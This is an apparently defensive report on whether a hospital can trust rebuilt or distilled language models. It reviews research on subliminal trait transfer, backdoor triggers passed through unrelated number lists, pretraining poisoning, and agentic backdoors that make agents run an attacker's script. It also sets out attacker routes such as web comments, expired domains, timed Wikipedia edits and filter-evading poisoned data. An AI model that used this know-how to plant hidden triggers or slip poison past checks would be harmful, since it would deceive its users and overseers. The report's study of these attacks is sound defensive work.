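Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. The student then takes one small training step, Δ_S, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some input. If the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs, then to a close approximation

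Δ_S·Δ_T = η|JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

where η is the learning rate and J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. JΔ_T is therefore the gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's. Since a square is never negative, the student never moves away from the direction in which the teacher moved, whatever the input is. If the teacher's fine-tuning taught it to love owls, imitating it on lists of numbers moves the student towards loving owls too.

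A model with two weights and one output shows how this works. Suppose fine-tuning changed the teacher's weights by (0.2, 0.1), and the student's learning rate is 0.1.

- On one prompt, raising either weight by 1 raises the output by 1, so J is (1, 1) and the gap is 0.3. The student's step is 0.1 × 0.3 × (1, 1) = (0.03, 0.03), and its product with the teacher's change is 0.009.
- On another prompt, J is (1, −3) and the gap is −0.1. The step is (−0.01, 0.03), and the product is 0.001, which is smaller but still positive.
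- A student with different starting weights might respond to the first prompt with a J of (−1, 1). Even if the gap were still 0.3, its step would be (−0.03, 0.03) and the product would be −0.003, so it would move away from the teacher's trait.

The theorem assumes that both models start from the same or very close weights and that each takes a single small step. The teacher's change must also affect its outputs on at least one of the inputs used, because otherwise the gap is zero and the student learns nothing. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the student's first update and may not hold through a whole training run.

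Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs unrelated to digits. The teacher learned to classify digits, while the student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then labelled an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, although it had never trained on one. Its updates pointed towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, but only very slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed this small component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing, but the student copied the extra outputs just as well.

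A hospital cannot use the same method as a defence, because calculating which component to remove requires examples of the trait. Liu and colleagues' defence, which cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, also requires measuring the trait it is meant to block.

### Why a fresh student seemed safe

The theorem does not guarantee transfer if the student starts from different weights, and early experiments suggested that transfer would then fail. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) later tested transfer from a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters in words. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised another Qwen model's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 9.5% after similar training, compared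 with 9.3% for its control, even though direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

The theorem shows that shared weights are enough for transfer under its assumptions, but it does not rule out transfer between networks with different weights. In a digit-recognition experiment, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found that transfer did not require closely matched starting weights but depended on whether the two networks had compatible output layers.

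### Transfer between different language models

Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the question systematically on language models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026). They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and DataDecide models with one billion, which let them vary the starting weights, the data order and the training corpus separately. They had to retrain two of the Pythia models because they found that the PolyPythias models released as having different starting weights did not use different seeds for those weights.

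Each teacher learned to complete 50 sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", with a particular animal, and then wrote number lists. The researchers trained each student on 10,000 of these lists and measured the probability it gave to that animal after 50 new openings. Each control student trained on lists from the teacher's base model, which had not learned the preference.

The researchers tried many training settings for each pair of models. An average across settings could hide transfer that occurred in only a few of them, so they counted exceedances, which are students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models and the same animal. To estimate how many exceedances chance would produce, they randomly reassigned the "control" label among comparable runs 20,000 times and recounted each time. When starting weights and data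 order both differed, 5,010 of 26,879 Pythia runs were exceedances, whereas 95% of the random reassignments produced at most 586.

The table shows how much the animal's probability rose among the exceedances, compared with each student's own control.

| What the teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median rise (percentage points) | Largest rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
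| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| DataDecide: everything | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| DataDecide: neither starting weights nor corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia and one DataDecide model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

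Transfer occurred in every row, so none of these shared properties is necessary, but transfer was usually far weaker between different models. The 0.8-point median overstates the typical effect because it excludes the 81% of runs that did not beat every control. However, the untuned Pythia models gave these animals a probability of only 0.11% to 1.24%, so a 0.8-point rise could be anywhere from a 65% increase to an eightfold one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

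Different starting weights gave much less protection in another set of experiments, which used logit distillation on the student's own continuations of ordinary text. Every Pythia student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, and sharing the teacher's starting weights did not consistently strengthen the effect. With models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, including some from other families, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

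Much of this transfer was visible in the teacher's probabilities. The researchers had removed animal words from the text, but the teacher still gave the animal's name a raised probability at many points where it did not appear. In tests that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation sharply reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. A hospital that distils from probabilities has the same problem, because filtering the text does not remove such signals from the probabilities.

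### A trigger that never appears in the data

A backdoor is a more complicated trait than a favourite animal, because the student has to acquire both a behaviour and its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could be passed on through unrelated data. They trained a teacher, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. It answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names. The teacher then wrote number lists containing no names or French, and the researchers distilled it into a student that started from the same Qwen model.

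The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names or no name. The 23.5% is an average over three runs, which ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The student also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not seen in training.

This differs from the backdoors that pass to students through common trigger words, because here no part of the trigger appeared in the distillation data, so checking the prompts for suspicious words would not have helped. French words could not have leaked through the probabilities either, because the researchers kept only the 29 tokens that occur in valid number lists.

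However, several choices made transfer easier. The two models shared a base, and the researchers used logit distillation. They also discarded lists that the original model would have written anyway, then kept the half of the remainder most characteristic of the teacher. A malicious supplier of training data could do the same, but a hospital that collected its own answers from the teacher would not.

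Both models were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here only in the attention layers. When the other layers had added weights too, the student never answered in French more than 1% of the time.

Sampled text passed on the trait much more weakly. A student that saw only the sampled numbers, from a somewhat different teacher, peaked at 17.0% and ended training at 8.5%. It needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and gave its first French answer after about 3.4 million examples.

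### What might carry the trait

Researchers disagree about how numbers can carry a preference, and their explanations have different implications for a buyer.

| Proposed carrier | What filtering or rewriting the data should do | What changing the student should do |
|---|---|---|
| A few telltale tokens | Stop most transfer if it removes or disrupts them | Help if the new student responds to them differently |
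| A direction in the model's internal activity | Little, if it removes only visible references to the trait | Help a lot, because other models use different directions |
| The frequency of each number | Help if it evens out the frequencies, but not if it only changes the order | Help less, because other models can learn the same frequencies |

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that leaving "divergence tokens" out of training removed most of the transfer of hidden traits. These are the tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. They make up only about 5% to 18% of the total, but a buyer would need teachers with other preferences to find them. Simpler measures, such as paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers, also worked in most cases.

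Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, favour the explanation based on internal activity. They found that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar shift. Cancelling the shift while the teacher wrote numbers removed nearly all the transfer. Steering vectors usually helped a model predict its own biased text, but an OLMo model's vectors made it worse at predicting a Qwen model's numbers. This would explain why traits rarely pass between model families.

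A single vector does not seem to explain all of the transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly to improve letter counting, and it scored 48.8%, while the best student scored 59.8%. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of instructed teachers did not imitate a steering vector at all. They think the numbers reflect accidental connections in the teacher's weights, and so can transfer a trait only to a student with the same connections. In support, they found that adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. But their account implies that shared starting weights are necessary, which Tang and colleagues' results contradict.

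To test the role of number frequencies, Tang et al. counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in DataDecide models. In larger models, Cloud et al. and Schrodi et al. had found that shuffling the numbers among a teacher's answers removed most of the effect. Each explanation may therefore be right for different models.

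### Choosing a student

A hospital that uses sequence distillation gains considerable protection by choosing a student unrelated to the teacher. With logit distillation, the choice of student may make little difference, which is another reason to prefer sampled text.

A student with random weights is unrelated to the teacher only if the hospital draws the random numbers itself. If the hospital copied the supplier's architecture and seed, the student would begin with the teacher's starting weights. In the Pythia experiments, the median rise among the exceedances was 6.0 points when the models shared only their starting weights and 0.8 when they shared neither starting weights nor data order. The DataDecide models showed no such difference, but using a new seed takes no extra effort.

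Starting from random weights may protect a student only early in training. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students from different points in their 143,000 steps of pretraining on teachers' probabilities. Students from step 2,000 acquired almost none of the preference, even from teachers that readily influenced more advanced students, but by step 4,000 students could acquire it. These students had learned language from ordinary text, whereas a hospital's student might learn it entirely from the teacher.

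The amount of data and the training method could have opposite effects on transfer. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, and distilling a general-purpose model takes far more. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that more data strengthens transfer, but also that transfer is typically absent when every weight can change freely, as in a student trained from scratch, and strong under LoRA. The absence of transfer when all weights are free is encouraging, but Tang and colleagues did observe transfer in a small Pythia model trained that way.

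Testing the finished student for the teacher's exact trait could miss a related one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared 30 possible answers at a time. In 75% of cases, the student's preference for some other answer rose more than its preference for the teacher's answer. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

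No published experiment appears to have tested whether a trigger can pass through unrelated data to a student from another family, or to one with random weights, which is also untested in ordinary distillation. Dubiński and colleagues used one base model for their backdoor. Tang and colleagues varied the student but tested only simple preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in models far smaller than a hospital would use. Neither study included an attacker who trained the teacher specifically to influence unrelated students. Number lists are also an unusually narrow medium. A hospital's teacher would write ordinary text, and other researchers have passed preferences between model families through such text after filtering out every explicit reference to the preference.

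## Whether vetted data can be trusted

A rebuild discards the supplier's weights, but the new model still has to learn from text. Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 on a mix of about six trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would get through about 40 million tokens a year and need 150,000 years to finish the mix. A hospital that rebuilds Olmo 3 because nobody can interpret its weights is therefore relying on text that nobody has read in full. If an attacker has planted backdoor examples in that text, the hospital will train the backdoor into its own model.

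The case for rebuilding a model is that text is easier to check and change than weights. A buyer can search a corpus for suspicious phrases, hash it to detect later changes, read a sample, delete a bad source and retrain, or use sources independent of the supplier. Attacking through the data is also harder than tampering with finished weights, where the attacker can test the backdoor before release. Text planted on the web works only if a crawler collects it, filters keep it, and its effect survives several stages of training by strangers.

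### How few documents an attacker needs

Reading a sample of the data is nearly useless if little enough of the data is poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from random weights. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

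Whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

Suppose the largest model's corpus consisted of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A buyer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. To have a 95% chance, the buyer would need to read about three million.

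The backdoor in this experiment was simple, and a program that looks for meaningless text could probably find the documents. The researchers also planted a backdoor that made a partly trained Pythia model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether either backdoor survives post-training.

### Whether poison survives post-training

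Results conflict on whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive later training. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), researchers in an earlier study poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four different goals, and three of the four effects measurably survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The exception was a backdoor meant to make the model answer harmful requests.

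Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen models from random weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user's own request might include. An attacker targeting a hospital could presumably use the hospital's name.

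The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 tries, after all post-training.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% success rate counts the attack as successful if any of 32 tries worked. The rate for a single request would be lower, but the result implies that it was still at least 8% on average. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never wrote the command without the trigger.

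These figures come from poisoned documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note that a certain folder now requires the command. When the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant gives the command, the path trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model, and the rare string never worked. The attacker did not need to know the architecture, the rest of the data or the chat format, which weakens the argument that a poisoner must foresee the training process.

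The dose was large, though, since 0.1% of the corpus is about half a million documents of the length used. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues did not try the file-path trigger at lower doses, so nobody knows how few documents the stronger attack needs.

Clean training worked much better against poisoning in two other experiments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues used short questions and answers to teach models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the share of comparisons that favoured the chosen company from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean fine-tuning lowered it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model that was never poisoned. In *Sequential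 Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that researchers had planted in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model during fine-tuning.

The kind of poison may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference with no trigger, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations could act on it directly. Clean data rarely covers the situation that sets off a trigger. Model size also had opposite effects in the two studies. After post-training, larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiments but kept less of the poison's effect in Graf and colleagues' experiments. A buyer therefore cannot count on post-training to remove the effects of poisoned data.

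### How an outsider gets text into a corpus

An attacker who doesn't own any websites can post comments on other people's. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a corpus like Dolma 3, the one behind Olmo 3. They simulated the comments on stored copies of web pages, so as not to harm real sites:

1. Of the pages in a large public crawl, 3.4% had comments.
2. On those pages, the program that extracts the text kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time.
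3. Of the pages that got that far, 5.5% passed the filters for language, quality and other features.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. To poison 250 pages, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random, but only about 6,500 of those would have a comment section. An automated program could do that. However, the comments averaged 38 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Many sites may also block automated posts in ways that can't be seen in a stored page. The same analysis found that advertisements are a poor way to insert poisoned text, because their text does not appear in the stored pages.

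Ai2 publishes its filters so that others can check and repeat its work, but an attacker can also run the same filters to find wording that passes.

An attacker can also change material that a dataset already lists. Some large image datasets contain only captions and links, and the domains in those links sometimes expire. Anyone can then buy an expired domain and put different images there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. In a local simulation, changing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers looked for signs of past attacks of this kind and found none.

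Wikipedia has a different weakness. It copies its articles twice a month in a predictable order, and developers train on these copies. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the copy keeps the edit even if volunteers soon undo it, as they usually do. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, without blocks or limits on editing, an attacker could get malicious edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles this way. The median for other languages was 8.2%.

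### What hashes prevent

If a dataset's compiler publishes hashes and downloaders check them, attacks through expired addresses fail, but downloaders also lose a lot of harmless material. Carlini and colleagues downloaded 3.3 million images in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, because websites often resize or recompress images.

Hashes don't stop the attack on Wikipedia, because whoever compiles the dataset would hash the poisoned copy. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back to give moderators time to catch bad edits. The researchers estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

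After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets studied added hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three datasets released in 2023, after the attack was public, still had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the copying schedule. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues wrote that current processing still did not distinguish a page's own text from its visitors' comments. They suggested stripping comments out, trusting pages with open comment forms less, and comparing successive copies of a page to spot new material. They have not tested how well these measures work.

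A complete stored corpus, such as Olmo 3's, avoids the problem of changed links but still contains anything malicious that was on a page when Ai2 collected it.

### Poison that filters cannot find

Searching and filtering work only if poisoned text differs recognisably from clean text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., February 2026) describes an attack that leaves very few recognisable differences. The attack adapts subliminal learning to the ordinary question-and-answer data that developers use for fine-tuning.

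Researchers prompted a teacher model to love a certain person, country or religion and to keep its answers short. The teacher then answered the 52,000 general prompts in the Alpaca set. The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. They also removed every answer that another language model, told about the attack, flagged for any sign of favouring the target. The remaining data looked like training data for brevity. For example, in the set meant to promote the United Kingdom, one answer to a question about programming was "A software intermediary".

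Models trained on these answers still began to name the target when asked for their favourite. The preference passed from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Ai2's OLMo 2, among others, but its strength was hard to predict. A Qwen model answered "Ronald Reagan" 96% of the time after training on the Reagan set, but answered "Catholicism" only 12% of the time after training on the Catholicism set.

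The researchers then tried eleven defences on the data, including a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after several of these defences. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random tenth | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
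| Compare word counts with a clean version of the data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Remove answers flagged by a model that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Remove answers flagged by a classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Have another model paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

No defence stopped the attack consistently, although some used far more information than a real buyer would have. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack, and paraphrasing reduced three of the four figures by half or more, so the data was not quite unfilterable. The same word counts and model judges easily caught a conventional backdoor that used the invented word "BadMagick".

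The biased teacher wrote all the answers in these datasets, except where the researchers mixed in clean ones. In those mixed sets, the poisoning's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. A buyer should therefore be able to weaken a hidden preference of this kind by mixing in data from other sources, though this would not dilute a trigger that depends on 250 documents.

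Partly clean data can still carry a backdoor. In another test, half of a 50,000-example set was clean, and the other half paired prompts reworded by a pro-Reagan model with answers from a pro-Catholic model. Student models trained on the set favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan. Filtering and paraphrasing the data again failed to prevent this.

Draganov and colleagues recommend checking the finished model, including its internal activity, as well as the data. When they audited models by asking directly about their preferences, a judge flagged a problem in every test of the simple pro-Reagan attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The audits did much worse on the version with a trigger. The researchers did not formally test whether human readers could spot the poison. All the student models had already been pretrained, so the results apply most directly to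 cases like a hospital fine-tuning a model on somebody else's examples.

### Poisoned data with a clean teacher

Distillation has the same weakness, even with a clean teacher. Ma and colleagues found a way for poisoned images to compromise a student image classifier, although one might expect the teacher to protect it by ignoring the trigger and giving the right answer.

In the experiment, the attacker makes tiny changes to a photograph of a deer until the clean teacher model classifies it as a frog. The attacker then adds a small white square in the corner and keeps the image only if the teacher's classification is still "frog". During distillation, the student model learns to associate the square with "frog" because the two repeatedly appear together. The researchers tested the student on ordinary deer photographs with only the square added. When they trained it with one standard method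 of altering the training images, it classified 99% of the test photographs as frogs, even when it learned only from the teacher's outputs and ignored the labels. A student trained on clean images made that mistake 3% to 4% of the time.

When the attacker altered a tenth of the deer, or 1% of all the training images, the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time. The attacker needs a way to find images that fool the teacher, which is easier if the teacher's weights are public. The study tested only image classifiers, with one pair of classes per dataset, so it is not direct evidence about language models. But it shows why the hospital should collect its own distillation prompts, however much it trusts the teacher.

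### Text written by other models

Many open datasets contain text that language models wrote, so anyone relying on the data must also trust the developers of those models. Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" for Olmo 3. That description is fair for much of the model, but some of the data can be traced only as far as another company's model.

Olmo 3's post-training data includes reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning, pairs of better and worse answers for preference training, and problems for reinforcement learning. Some of the reasoning is synthetic. Synthetic reasoning is also used earlier, in a 100-billion-token stage that prepares the base model for post-training. For that stage, Ai2 used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write reasoning about mathematics and programming, and GPT-4.1 to rewrite an existing set of mathematical solutions. Ai2 also included reasoning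 from several older synthetic datasets.

A hospital can download and read this text, but it cannot rebuild GPT-4.1 because OpenAI has not released the weights or the training data. GPT-4.1 was also one of the two teachers that wrote poisoned answers for Draganov and colleagues. They had to instruct it to be biased, and there is no evidence that OpenAI has hidden a preference in its ordinary output, but the hospital cannot check this. A hospital that rebuilds a model to avoid trusting AI companies may not realise that it still depends on one.

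Ai2 kept some of the synthetic examples only if a program confirmed that the answer was correct. This check limits how a malicious writer could alter the answers, but the wording of the reasoning before each answer can still carry a preference. Models also select training text. Ai2 crawled a hand-picked list of websites, then used a classifier to keep the top 2.83% of what it found. A tampered classifier could let poisoned pages through, but a buyer can replace a small classifier much more easily than GPT-4.1.

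A rebuilder could leave out the model-written text. When Ai2 tested a version of the 100-billion-token stage without reasoning and instruction data, the base model's average score fell from 50.7 to 48.8, and its mathematics score fell from 48.7 to 43.1. A hospital that wants summaries of patient records could tolerate that loss. Replacing the synthetic post-training examples would be harder.

### What "vetted" can mean

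A buyer should say which checks "vetted" refers to, because more thorough checks cover far less text. The volumes below are for Olmo 3's data, except in the last row, which assumes 100 full-time readers.

| Check | Volume | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Record each document's origin and hash it | 9 trillion tokens, the whole cleaned pool | Anything already in the text |
| Filter by program and search for suspicious phrases | 6 trillion tokens, the pretraining mix | Poison in ordinary prose |
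| Use only sources with known editors or moderators | Much less: Wikipedia is 0.067% of documents | Edits timed to the copying schedule |
| Have people read everything | 4 billion tokens a year | Preferences with no visible sign |

Four billion tokens would be enough to pretrain a model with about 200 million parameters, at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but a model that size is too small to be a useful general assistant. Fine-tuning needs far less text. One person could read 52,000 examples of 100 words each in about nine weeks.

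The hospital can therefore set different standards for different stages. For pretraining, it could accept recorded origins, hashes and automatic filters. For fine-tuning, it could require people it knows to have written or read every example. This puts the most careful checks on the stage where a small dataset has the most influence, but the hospital remains exposed to poisoned pretraining text whose effects survive fine-tuning.

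### When the problem shrinks

The supplier probably trained on much of the same web text that the hospital would use, so the hospital already faces the risk of poisoned text with the supplied model. Rebuilding can remove the supplier's ability to tamper with the weights. If the hospital also picks the data independently, the supplier has no more influence over the new model than anyone else who can post on the web. This helps a hospital whose main worry is its supplier, but it gives no extra protection against an outsider who poisons public text. A hospital that filters its data less carefully than the supplier did could end up worse off.

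If the supplier chose the data or generated it with its own models, the hospital still has to trust the supplier, only at an earlier stage. Replaying the training can prove which data the supplier used, but not that the data is clean.

Training one model on several independent sources can increase the risk of poisoning. If each source had a 5% chance of containing enough poison to plant a trigger, a model trained on ten of them would have about a 40% chance of acquiring at least one. The hospital would benefit more from independent sources if it trained two models on separate sources and ran both. A trigger planted in one set of sources would normally affect only one model, and staff could review the cases where the outputs differ. This would roughly double the cost. It suits a task such as sorting letters into urgent and routine much better than writing summaries, because even two models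 without triggers will often word a summary differently.

Training data is also more useful than weights when an attack is discovered after training. If researchers find that somebody planted a phrase on thousands of websites, a hospital that kept its corpus can search for the phrase, delete the documents that contain it and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any of them. A hospital that has only the supplied weights can test the phrase on the model, but it cannot find out what else the same attacker planted.
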